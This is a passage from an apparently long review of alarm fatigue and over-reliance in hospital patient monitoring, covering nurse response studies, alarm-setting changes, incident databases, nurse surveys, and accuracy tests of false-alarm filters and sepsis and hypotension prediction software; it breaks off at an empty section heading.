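| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none had |
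| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Workload clearly matters. Nurses with one patient answered about three times as fast as nurses with more than two, which agrees with the laboratory experiments in which a third task made students ignore alarms. But nurses also used what they knew. They responded faster to alarms for the conditions most likely to be fatal and to children who had already needed help that day. They took longer when a parent was there to call them, relying on the parent much as they might rely on a silent monitor.

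Nurses in a Dutch neonatal ICU behaved similarly. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues pointed a camera at the door of each of ten infants' private rooms and took a picture every five seconds for about 2,400 hours. The nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device. When a critical alarm occurred with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26 per cent of the time.

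Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded while no nurse was in the room ended within ten seconds, before anyone could have got there. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms. They responded most readily to an infant with late-onset sepsis, and least readily to an infant with chronic lung disease who set off 1,573 alarms.

Meyer's analysis can be used to estimate how much of this neglect is sensible. In the 2014–15 footage, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. If a missed event is as bad as 200 needless checks, as in the earlier example, a ward nurse who knows nothing else about an alarm does slightly better not to respond. In the children's ICU, where about one alarm in eight was actionable, by the same calculation a nurse should respond every time. The long delays there are harder to excuse, although the share of useful alarms must have been much lower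 among children who had just set off 80 useless ones.

Two findings from the second film still point towards fatigue. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded more slowly at the end of the working day, which good judgement would not explain. Nurses with more than a year's experience were also slower. Years of useless alarms may have made them less responsive, or they could have become better at recognising which alarms were useless. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing how quickly experienced and new nurses reach a child who needs help.

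Neither film contains enough such cases. Most of the response times measure how fast nurses reach children who turn out to be fine, but *c* concerns only alarms that mark a real event. Estimating *c* to within ten percentage points would take around 90 actionable alarms. At the rate in the second film, that means roughly 1,000 hours of video, and comparing two groups of nurses would take at least twice as much.

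### Cutting the number of alarms

The easiest alarms to remove are those for brief dips in blood oxygen. A hospital can lower the limit, lengthen the delay before the alarm sounds, or both. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* tested different settings on stored ICU data. A limit of 88 per cent with a 25-second delay gave 62 per cent fewer alarms than a limit of 90 per cent with a 15-second delay. At every setting, a tenth of the patients caused more than half of the alarms.

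A calculation on stored data shows how many alarms a change would remove, but not how the change would affect patients. Drew and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier analysis of stored data, which found that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have removed 70 per cent of alarms. When they published, they were finishing a randomised trial at UCSF of an 88 per cent limit with a 20-second delay, designed to measure harm to patients as well as the reduction in alarms.

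Hospitals that changed their alarm settings saw similar drops. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2011) reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital cut oxygen alarms by 63 per cent by lowering the limit from 90 to 88 per cent in a step-down unit, which takes patients too ill for a general ward but who don't need intensive care. Dartmouth's hospital set a much lower limit of 80 per cent, with a 15-second delay. Calls to the emergency team and transfers to intensive care fell.

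Dartmouth's result is encouraging for general wards, where Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports 4.2 alarms per 24 monitored hours with such settings and 83 with critical-care settings. But continuous monitoring itself may have helped these patients, whom nurses would otherwise have checked only from time to time. ICU patients already have monitors, and they may need help long before their oxygen saturation falls to 80 per cent.

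Since a few patients cause most of the alarms, adjusting limits for each patient looks better than changing them for everyone, but staff don't do it much. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that only half of the patients had their heart-rate limits changed, and that the changes usually came too late to make much difference.

Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that prompted nurses in a 56-bed medical ICU to adjust alarm limits. When a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside, a window suggested adjusting the limit if staff had already silenced that alarm five times in half an hour, or if the patient had been outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time. The software never changed a limit itself.

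Alarms of the types that the software addressed fell by 4.7 per cent, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour, between the two months before the change and the two months after. For a nurse with two patients, that means about four fewer in a twelve-hour shift, out of about 92. Arterial pressure alarms fell by 16 per cent, but oxygen alarms did not fall, perhaps because the unit had already lowered the oxygen limit to 88 per cent and lengthened the alarm delay. Fewer nurses afterwards reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. The study had no comparison unit, and two of the paper's authors worked for Philips, which makes the software.

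Hospitals can also cut alarms by switching off whole categories. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a transplant and cardiac ICU disabled alarms for atrial fibrillation, pauses and missed beats, among others, and trained its nurses, but this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Switching alarms off can also leave events unnoticed, which a count of alarms does not measure. Drew and colleagues consider an alarm at the start of atrial fibrillation useful because the patient may need prompt treatment. Without that alarm, a nurse will notice the change only by looking at the screen or the patient.

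### Fewer alarms, same response time

Reducing alarms does not always speed up nurses' responses. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a project that reduced alarms from bedside cardiac monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators. Four months after the changes, alarms had fallen from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response time had not improved. Observers recorded alarms and response times for 20 minutes at a time.

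One explanation is that a large cut in alarms may change behaviour on one unit and not on another, depending on what share of the alarms were useful beforehand. Even if the project removed only useless alarms, a fall from 4.5 to 1.3 would multiply the useful share by about 3.5. In the Philadelphia children's ICU, that would raise it from 12.9 to 45 per cent, above the 39 per cent at which people in the laboratory responded quickly. On the ward, it would rise from 1 to 3.5 per cent, and a nurse would have no more reason to hurry than before.

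Another explanation is that four months may be too short for nurses to regain trust in alarms they have learned to discount for years. Or response time may depend mainly on how many patients a nurse has, as the second Philadelphia film suggests, in which case reducing alarms would do little to speed up responses without more staff. Fewer alarms still spare nurses effort. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that limits adjusted to the patient gave lower scores on a standard workload questionnaire than the manufacturer's defaults. Effort is easier to measure than safety, though, and reducing it does not necessarily make patients safer.

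### Whether the projects could have detected harm

Ruppel and colleagues reviewed every death and resuscitation during their study and found none linked to alarm management. This check is more direct than those in most of the other projects, but it covers only the worst outcomes and would miss a patient who recovered after nurses arrived ten minutes late.

The study was also too small for a finding of no harm to be reassuring. Ruppel and colleagues had 659 patients after installing the software. If a review finds no alarm-related event among that many patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 220. The 56-bed unit admitted the 659 patients in two months.

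Counting all cardiac and respiratory arrests, whatever their cause, is no easier. In Drew's five ICUs, 17 patients had one during the month. If a new oxygen limit raised that number by a fifth, the hospital would need about 25 months of data before the change and 25 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual statistical threshold. Staffing, treatments and patients would also change in that time, so a before-and-after comparison could still give the wrong answer.

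As described, none of these projects measured whether nurses checked patients without an alarm prompting them. All three tracked alarms, but Ruppel and colleagues otherwise recorded only nurses' opinions and adverse events, the transplant unit only nurses' attitudes, and the project with the 70 per cent reduction only response times. A hospital can't tell from these data whether nurses with quieter monitors spent the time they saved at the bedside or stopped going there unless an alarm sounded.

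*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns that a lower alarm count is not an improvement if important signals arrive late or if the work of watching shifts to nurses. Nurses would then do more checking at the expense of other care. The same warning applies to software that filters out probable false alarms. Developers usually test the accuracy of this software on stored recordings.

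Researchers could have answered part of the question with the cameras in Philadelphia, which filmed every door and window through which staff could see the child. Footage from before and after a cut in alarms would show how often nurses looked in when no alarm had sounded.

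## Incident reports, surveys and interviews

Deaths linked to alarms are rare on any one ward, so films and alarm logs seldom capture one. Incident databases gather such deaths from across the United States, and surveys and interviews record what nurses think of their alarms and software. These sources contain much more about alarm fatigue than about over-reliance, probably because a nurse can remember an alarm she ignored but not a check she never thought to make.

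### Deaths in the databases

The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits US hospitals, keeps a database of serious incidents, most of which hospitals report voluntarily. Its warning notice *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counts 98 alarm-related events in that database between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. All but four of the events happened in hospitals, mostly in intensive care, general medicine, emergency departments and wards that monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely.

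| Contributing factor | Events (of 98) |
|---|---|
| Staff had wrongly turned the alarm off | 36 |
| Alarm system absent or inadequate | 30 |
| Alarm not audible in all areas | 25 |
| Wrong alarm settings | 21 |

The numbers add up to 112 because one event can have several causes. Lewandowska and colleagues describe all 98 events as wrong or late reactions to an alarm, but in many of them staff heard no alarm because it was off, missing or out of earshot.

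The Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but gives no count for it and lists it separately from the factors in its database. Fatigue may well explain some of the 36 alarms that staff turned off, but a nurse might also turn an alarm off while washing a patient and forget to turn it back on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a separate database of device problems. According to the Commission's notice, it contains 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, a figure industry experts consider too low. The dates are uncertain, as the Joint Commission's press release (2013) refers to "a recent four-year period" and The Hospitalist gives 2005 to 2008. The average is about 103 deaths a year over the longer period and about 140 over four years.

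Both figures are several times the Commission's average of about 23 deaths a year, probably more because of who reports to each database than because of what happened to patients. Neither total comes with a denominator, such as the number of monitored patients or of emergencies in which an alarm brought help in time. If reported deaths rose after hospitals installed new monitors, the cause could be worse care, more monitors or more diligent reporting. The Commission warns against using its data to judge how frequent these events are or whether they are increasing.

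The databases also over-represent failures in which an alarm sounded. Someone has to connect a death with an alarm before reporting it as alarm-related, which is easy when the monitor sounded for an hour. If a patient died because staff trusted a quiet monitor, the hospital would be more likely to record the death as a late diagnosis.

### One death in intensive care

The Commission's notice retells a case from a 2011 *Boston Globe* article. In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. Alarms went off as his heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell, but staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then, lack of oxygen had irreversibly damaged his brain. Several days later he was taken off life support and died.

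The monitor detected this emergency, and the failure was in *c* in the formula for *D*. Staff responded to the most urgent alarm, but only the earlier, lower-priority alarms came in time to help. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped this man. Removing other patients' false alarms might have made his alarms stand out, though the Commission doesn't report how many alarms staff heard that day or how many patients each nurse had.

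Lewandowska and colleagues describe another death, in which staff did not respond to an alarm for a low heart rate. Investigators from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed, because the nurses could not recall hearing the alarms. This does not establish fatigue, since the nurses would also not recall an alarm that was too quiet to hear, as in some of the Commission's events. A hospital would fix a quiet alarm by making it louder or relaying it to the nurse, but would address fatigue by reducing the number of alarms.

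### What US hospitals must do about alarms

The Commission first set a goal for alarm safety in 2003, according to the hospital equipment trade magazine 24x7, in which an interviewee recalled speakers that were taped over or disconnected. It set a new goal after the 2013 notice. The Joint Commission's *R3 Report Issue 5* (2013) describes two phases. The first, starting on 1 January 2014, was meant to make hospitals more aware of the risks, and the second to make them reduce those risks. The second phase was due to begin in January 2016, according to Health Facilities Management's *Joint Commission issues report on clinical alarm safety goal* (2014).

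On 1 January 2026 the Commission replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with a chapter called National Performance Goals, a change that added no new requirements according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The alarm requirement continues as NPG.01.05.01 and has two parts in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025):

- The hospital identifies its most important alarms. It considers the views of its clinical staff, the danger if an alarm fails or goes unanswered, whether the alarm is needed or only adds to noise and fatigue, its own past incidents, and published guidelines.
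- The hospital writes policies for those alarms. They cover suitable settings, when staff may change a limit or disable an alarm, who has the authority to do so, how staff monitor and respond, and how they check that each alarm works and is detectable.

These rules address most of the causes in the 2013 table. But a hospital can meet them without measuring how quickly nurses respond, and the rules don't cover what nurses do while alarms are silent.

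Another 2026 requirement is more relevant to that question. Hospitals must have a committee review resuscitation cases, and the Commission suggests looking at how often patients showed early signs of deterioration before a cardiac arrest. Such a review would find emergencies that staff had missed, including some in which no alarm sounded. However, the suggestion covers only patients in unmonitored or non-critical-care units, so it excludes intensive care.

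### What alarm-fatigue questionnaires measure

Surveys of alarm fatigue mostly collect nurses' opinions of alarms. The Healthcare Technology Foundation ran a US survey in 2005–06 and repeated it in 2011 and 2016, and other researchers have since used the questionnaire. Respondents rate statements about alarms on a five-point scale and rank nine obstacles to managing alarms by importance. The share of nurses who thought nuisance alarms were too frequent was 81 per cent in 2006, 76 per cent in 2011 and 87 per cent in 2016.

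Lewandowska and colleagues reviewed seven studies covering 389 intensive care nurses in five countries. Four of the studies used this questionnaire. In one study, 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue may cause staff to silence or ignore alarms too often, and 52 per cent didn't know how to prevent it. The reviewers acknowledge that their review does not show the level of alarm fatigue.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) maps 13 mostly quantitative articles, included regardless of quality. In one article, 75 per cent of nurses said alarms increased their physical exhaustion and 86.9 per cent said alarms interfered with their work. In another, most nurses felt indifferent when alarms kept repeating.

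Bråberg and colleagues also cite the 93 per cent figure from the 2020 review, but they write that the nurses reported that fatigue *led to* silencing or ignoring alarms. The earlier wording, that it *may* do so, is an opinion about what fatigue can cause. A reader who sees only the later version would think that nearly every nurse had admitted to silencing or ignoring alarms because of fatigue.

A high fatigue score can have causes other than alarms. Bråberg and colleagues report that nurses with burnout or compassion fatigue, exhaustion from caring for people who suffer, appear more susceptible to alarm fatigue. An exhausted nurse might rate her alarms more negatively even on a quiet unit.

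Staff opinions change with the number of alarms, though perhaps not in proportion. Lewandowska and colleagues describe a US hospital that cut its alarms by 30 per cent, after which 12 per cent fewer staff said that nuisance alarms occurred too often. Survey figures like these don't show whether anyone reached a patient sooner, so self-reported fatigue can't replace the response times that researchers have measured on film. To test whether the two are related, researchers would have to give the questionnaire to the nurses they filmed.

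Nurses in a study that Bråberg and colleagues reviewed said they paid less attention to alarms during visiting hours. In the second Philadelphia video study, nurses likewise responded more slowly when a child's family was in the room.

### Reassurance from a quiet monitor or a low score

Bråberg and colleagues describe two deaths that suggest the danger of depending on a monitor that cannot warn staff. In one, staff turned off a patient's alarms after an operation and did not turn them back on. The patient developed breathing difficulties that nobody recognised, and died. In the other, a patient died of an unrecognised lack of oxygen because the monitoring equipment was off.

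From across a room, staff can't tell a disabled alarm from a working one on a stable patient, because both are silent. Frequent independent checks might have saved both patients, so these were failures of *v* as well as of equipment. The accounts don't show whether staff took the silence as a good sign or were busy elsewhere. The São Paulo survey answers about excessive reliance on alarms don't settle this question either.

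Controlling alarms remotely can also remove a reason to go to the bedside. German nurses in Lewandowska and colleagues' review liked the idea of cancelling irrelevant alarms from a phone or tablet. This would save them many unnecessary walks, but on some of those walks they would have noticed something the monitor doesn't measure. Lewandowska and colleagues write that staff already silence alarms at the central station without checking the patient.

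Early warning scores, in which a high total is a signal to get help, raise a similar problem on general wards, because staff can take a low total as a reason not to call a doctor. The Commission's 2026 goals require hospitals to write down early warning signs and the action staff should take, though not to use a score. Staff can misread the absence of those signs in the same way.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues' estimate for general wards implies 20 deterioration events in 1,000 patient-days. A score that detects 70 per cent of them misses six. Suppose a nurse is worried about one of those six patients, who looks grey and has become quiet. If she calls the doctor anyway, the low score has done no harm. If she waits for the score to rise, or the doctor decides not to come because it is low, the score has delayed care.

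Surveys give little idea of how often this happens, because they record whether nurses agree with a score, not what they did when they were worried about a patient with a low score. The closest figures come from *Risky Business*, by National Nurses United, a US union that has criticised hospitals' use of AI. About half of the nurses surveyed said their hospitals used algorithms to rate how much care each patient needs. About two-thirds of nurses said the rating did not match their own assessment, and 29 per cent said they could not override it. The union's summary doesn't distinguish ratings that were too low, which could lead to false reassurance, from ratings that were too high.

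In what appears to be the same survey, 40 per cent of nurses whose hospitals used software to predict outcomes or complications could not change the score to reflect their own judgement, according to the Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company. If a nurse can't correct a score she thinks is too low, the next shift will see the score but perhaps not her reasons for doubting it.

### Alerts that nurses resist

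Most published accounts from nurses describe alerts that called for action they thought wrong or pointless. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* opens with Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. The patient was on dialysis, so extra fluid could have collected in her lungs. Hart objected, and refused when the charge nurse insisted. A doctor stepped in and instead gave dopamine, which raises blood pressure.

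By Hart's account, the charge nurse showed automation bias, since she followed the alert despite contrary evidence a colleague had pointed out. But fluid is a common first treatment for suspected sepsis with low blood pressure, so she might have given the same order without the software. The story still shows that one sceptical person may not be enough. In Festor's simulation, the doctor who doubted the advice could reject it, whereas Hart had to defy a senior colleague.

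Distrust also builds up through frequent false alarms. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, said in Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that there were so many false alarms that it was hard to tell which were accurate.

The most recent collection of such accounts is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre that campaigns against the power of AI companies. According to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), an article on the report in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park accept that they can't tell how common the experiences are. The hospital company HCA, whose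 scheduling software they criticise, replied that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of its effects.

Wells and Park examine scheduling, camera monitoring and record-keeping rather than alarms, and their opening story of a nurse called Susan is a fictional composite. Two of the real accounts are still relevant to patient monitoring. In one, HCA's scheduling software left an intensive care shift severely short of staff, though HCA says its nursing managers can override the schedule. If the account is accurate, the software affected both *c* and *v* by leaving each nurse with more patients, without producing any alerts.

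The other account comes from a nurse in Nevada whose hospital had replaced the staff who sat with patients at risk of falling. A remote worker now watched patients in five facilities. Independent checking decreased because the hospital removed the people who did it, and would have decreased even if the nurses had not trusted the new system. Neither the nurse nor the report gives fall rates from before and after the change.

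TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports a larger survey from outside the unions that also found nurses uneasy. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Two-thirds used AI-driven risk alerts. Only 38 per cent felt safe overriding AI, and 49 per cent used workarounds to reduce alerts. Many of these nurses may therefore follow advice they doubt and avoid alerts they could have used, and they could do both without trusting the software.

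A third of them also said they were less willing to report a near miss. If that is common, incident databases will contain even fewer of the cases where software misled staff or failed to warn them.

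## Accuracy studies on past patient records and what they leave out

Incident reports and nurses' accounts appear only after a hospital has installed an alarm. Before that, the evidence for new alarm software usually comes from tests on past patients' recordings. Developers ask experts which alarms marked a real event, run the software and count how often it was right. These tests are inexpensive and put no patient at risk. But no nurse hears the alarms, so the tests can estimate the sensitivity *s* in the formula for *D* but not *c* or *v*.

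*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 publications. Most tried to remove technically false alarms, and few dealt with non-actionable ones. The reviewers expected bias because many of the publications were feasibility studies by the people who had built the system.

### A contest to silence false alarms

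In 2015 PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, ran a public contest. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms, from ICUs in four US and European hospitals. At least two experts judged each alarm, and the organisers used it only if two-thirds agreed on whether it was true. Teams built their programs on 750 alarms, and the organisers tested them on the other 500. Each program received the five minutes of heart and pulse signals before an alarm and had to let the alarm through or silence it. The score was:

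$$Score = 100 \times \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + 5 \times FN}$$

*TP* is the number of true alarms let through, *TN* false alarms silenced, *FP* false alarms let through and *FN* true alarms silenced. Silencing a true alarm therefore carries five times the penalty of letting a false one through.

The winning program, by Plešinger and colleagues, let through 92 per cent of true alarms, silenced 88 per cent of false ones, and scored 81. The test set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones, so the program silenced about 302 false alarms and 13 alarms for real emergencies.

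A penalty of five for silencing a true alarm is mild when the rhythm is life-threatening. On the same test set, a program that let every alarm through would score 31, and one that silenced all 500 would score 30. If the penalty were 200, the ratio of harm between a missed event and an unnecessary check in the theory section's example, the winner would score about 15, half the score for letting every alarm through. The winner and the unaltered monitor would score the same at a penalty of about 75. Li, Johnson and Mark, who rebuilt the winning program, write in *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* (2017) that the share of true alarms silenced should arguably be zero in clinical use.

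That standard may be too strict, because silencing a true alarm does harm only if staff would have acted on it. Suppose staff act on 60 per cent of true alarms, and a filter then silences 8 per cent of them. Ignoring patients whom staff would find without an alarm, the filter helps if staff now act on more than about 65 per cent of the remaining true alarms. If they acted on 90 per cent before, they would have to act on about 98 per cent. The same filter, with the same contest score, could therefore help a unit with severe alarm fatigue and harm an attentive one.

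### Filters since 2025

Studies of newer filters mostly use VTaC, a public set of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals, of which about 29 per cent are true. Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest alarm type for the leading entrants in 2015. The table includes one recent filter tested on the older data.

| Filter | Alarms | True alarms silenced | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
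| Plešinger and colleagues, 2015 | Five rhythms | 8% | 88% |
| Ramachandran, 2026 | Five rhythms | 41% | 85% |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues, 2026 | Ventricular tachycardia | 4% | about 87% |
| Syed and Yasaei, 2026 | Ventricular tachycardia | 1.5% | 75% |

In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) trained their software to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure wave as well as to classify alarms as true or false. A loose electrode can make the heart signal look like a deadly rhythm, but it has no matching effect on blood pressure. Their score of 85 beat the previous best of 80 among comparable methods. This is progress for ventricular tachycardia, since the 2015 winner silenced about 17 per cent of true alarms for that rhythm.

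In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) set a limit in advance that lets their software silence alarms only if, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 5 per cent of the silenced alarms are genuine. Clinicians could easily misread this as a limit on the share of genuine alarms silenced, which is the figure they would ask about. In the worst of three runs on the standard test set, the software silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 genuine ones. In a larger analysis, relaxing the limit from 5 to 10 per cent raised the number of genuine alarms silenced from 105 to 690 out of 4,323. Syed and Yasaei say that nothing in their work is validated for bedside use.

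Other headline figures also obscure how many true alarms were suppressed. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, reports an AUROC of 0.82, but at the threshold he used, his software classed 65 of 158 true alarms as false. He calls this performance insufficient for use on its own. Under the contest formula, the software would still score about 50, well above the 32 for leaving those alarms unfiltered. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* emphasises a specificity of 86 per cent, but its reported specificity, accuracy and precision together imply that the filter silenced about 22 per cent of true alarms.

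Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, built a filter that kept 94 per cent of true alarms, and 95 per cent of the alarms it let through were true. But according to Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues, the filter uses data recorded after the alarm. A bedside monitor would have to delay the alarm to collect that data.

Even an excellent filter for one heart rhythm would barely reduce the noise on a unit. In the five ICUs in Drew's study, silencing three-quarters of the false ventricular tachycardia alarms would remove about 2,500 alarms a month. Each occupied bed would have roughly one fewer alarm a day, out of 187.

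Contest data also leave out much of what nurses hear. In *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, on the challenge's website, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) explain that they took at most three alarms of each kind from any patient, at least five minutes apart, so the data don't capture a monitor that sounds all night. Every recording also involves an alarm that sounded, so the data omit emergencies that the monitor missed, and a filter can only lower sensitivity.

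### Alerts per patient and alerts per shift

Studies usually score software that predicts deterioration patient by patient, so the results don't show how often it would interrupt staff. Suppose two programs check every patient every 15 minutes and both flag the same 18 patients out of 100. One sends a single alert when a patient's score first passes the threshold. The other repeats the alert every 15 minutes while the score stays high, for an average of six hours. Both have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value per patient, but the first sends 18 alerts and the second sends 432.

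*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), on predicting low blood pressure during surgery, counts only new warnings but acknowledges that a persistent alert may still matter clinically. It also notes that a threshold set to produce a given number of alerts can produce a different number in new patients, so a ward that had agreed to two alerts a shift might get four.

A summary score can also make a model's alerts seem better than they are. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79. At the threshold its developers chose, the model detected 27 per cent of deterioration events and sent about three false alerts for every true one. The developers suggest using it mainly as a continuous risk score, with alerts only for the highest-risk patients.

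*Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, which tested forecasting methods on ICU records, simulated an alarm with 85 per cent sensitivity and 38 per cent fewer false alarms than a simple threshold. The simulation leaves out workload over a shift, links between different patients' alarms and how staff respond. Since a few patients cause most alarms, a cut of that size could make a large difference to one nurse's shift and almost none to her colleagues'.

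### Patients whom staff already suspect

An alert is useful only if staff learn something new from it. If a doctor has already taken blood cultures and started antibiotics, a sepsis alert an hour later may count as a correct prediction without helping the patient.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied case. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, not limited to intensive care. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the software flagged 18 per cent of all stays but only a third of the 2,552 with sepsis.

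It flagged 843 of those 2,552 stays, but staff had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of them. The alert might have changed treatment in only about one in 38 of all flagged stays. The positive predictive value of 12 per cent, or about one in eight, makes the alerts look several times more useful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing of the software's predictions in 77,582 hospital stays, also at Michigan. Predictions made up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis had an AUROC of 0.62. When they excluded predictions made after staff had shown that they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

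Staff recognise the obvious cases early, so a test on only the remaining cases is difficult for any method. An AUROC near 0.5 on such a test partly reflects how good the staff were. But these are also the cases for which a hospital would buy an alert.

Epic has since released a second version, and its test results are in the first section. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had also changed how it defines the onset of sepsis and advised hospitals to adjust the software to their own patients. Kamran and colleagues' data come from 2018 to 2020, so a hospital that uses the second version would need to repeat their test on it.

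In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction made by BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, for 212 patients in a Bern ICU. Nurses and doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the researchers found that 16.5 per cent of all BEACON alarms fell in a patient's first hour. Doctors are already at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped notifying them of those alerts.

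The log also showed that BEACON's risk scores depended on how recently a patient's lactate had been tested. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Lactate is a substance in the blood that can rise when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors measure it more often in patients they are worried about. The software was partly using a recent test as a sign of that worry. Its developers had looked for this effect in stored records and found little, but they had excluded moments when blood pressure or lactate values were missing.

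This flaw could make over-reliance worse. A nurse who sees a low score might decide that the patient doesn't need a blood test. Without a new test, the score falls further, which seems to confirm her decision. BEACON still ranked patients well by the usual measure, with AUROCs for circulatory failure of 0.87 in men and 0.81 in women.

Alarms may also lead doctors to order more tests. In the four hours after a BEACON alarm, the probability of a lactate test was 74 per cent, compared with 60 per cent at other times. Noori and colleagues can't tell whether the alarms caused the extra tests, because doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

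### Leaving out the difficult cases

Researchers must choose which stretches of a record to score, and their choice can make the task much easier than it is on a ward. Critics say this happened with the Hypotension Prediction Index. Edwards Lifesciences developed this software to predict low blood pressure several minutes ahead, mainly during surgery, from the pressure wave in an artery. Hatib and colleagues (2018), who built it, reported 88 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity for predictions made 15 minutes ahead.

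Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, object to how the index's developers chose their examples. Low blood pressure here means an average pressure below 65 mmHg. To represent patients who were not about to have an episode, the developers used periods when the pressure stayed above 75. They left out the many moments when it was between 65 and 75 but did not then fall below 65, although a prediction would be most useful at those moments.

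Suppose that 50 of 1,000 stretches of recording come just before an episode, and that the pressure in those 50 is between 65 and 75. Another 200 are in the same range but are not followed by an episode, and in the other 750 the pressure is above 75. The simple rule "alert below 75" catches all 50 episodes.

| Rule "alert below 75" | 200 in-between stretches left out | All stretches included |
|---|---|---|
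| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 79% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 20% |

The example's tidy groups exaggerate the effect, but they show how a rule that only repeats the current blood pressure can look like a perfect forecast. In a 2023 research letter, Mulder and colleagues reported that average blood pressure predicted low blood pressure about as well as the index did. Defenders of the index cite trials in which patients had less low blood pressure when staff used it. Those trials tested the alert together with treatment instructions, so they can't show whether the alert predicts better than the blood pressure on the screen.

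Developers can guard against this problem by comparing their model with a simple one. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, which doesn't concern the index, compares its forecasts with those of a model that uses only the last blood pressure reading.

Selection also affects studies of alarm filters. Dey, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact*, kept only alerts with at least five minutes of data, mostly outside the limits. They then split the first three minutes of each alert into three parts, turning 216 breathing-rate alerts into 648 examples. About three-quarters were real. The five-minute rule would exclude many alarms on a real unit, such as those in Joshi's neonatal ICU that end within seconds. Selection is a milder problem for the VTaC filters, whose data set excludes alarms on which the experts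 were uncertain.

Software can also fail when it moves to another hospital. Roy van Mierlo, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, found that an American prediction model for intensive care could not be used as is in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch trade outlet ICT&health. American hospitals do some blood tests more often, for example, which changes the data the model uses. His own models will first run on new patients without staff acting on the predictions, a stage he expects to take about two years. This silent test avoids hand-picked data, but it can't show whether staff would come to rely on the software.

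### Accurate predictions that harm patients

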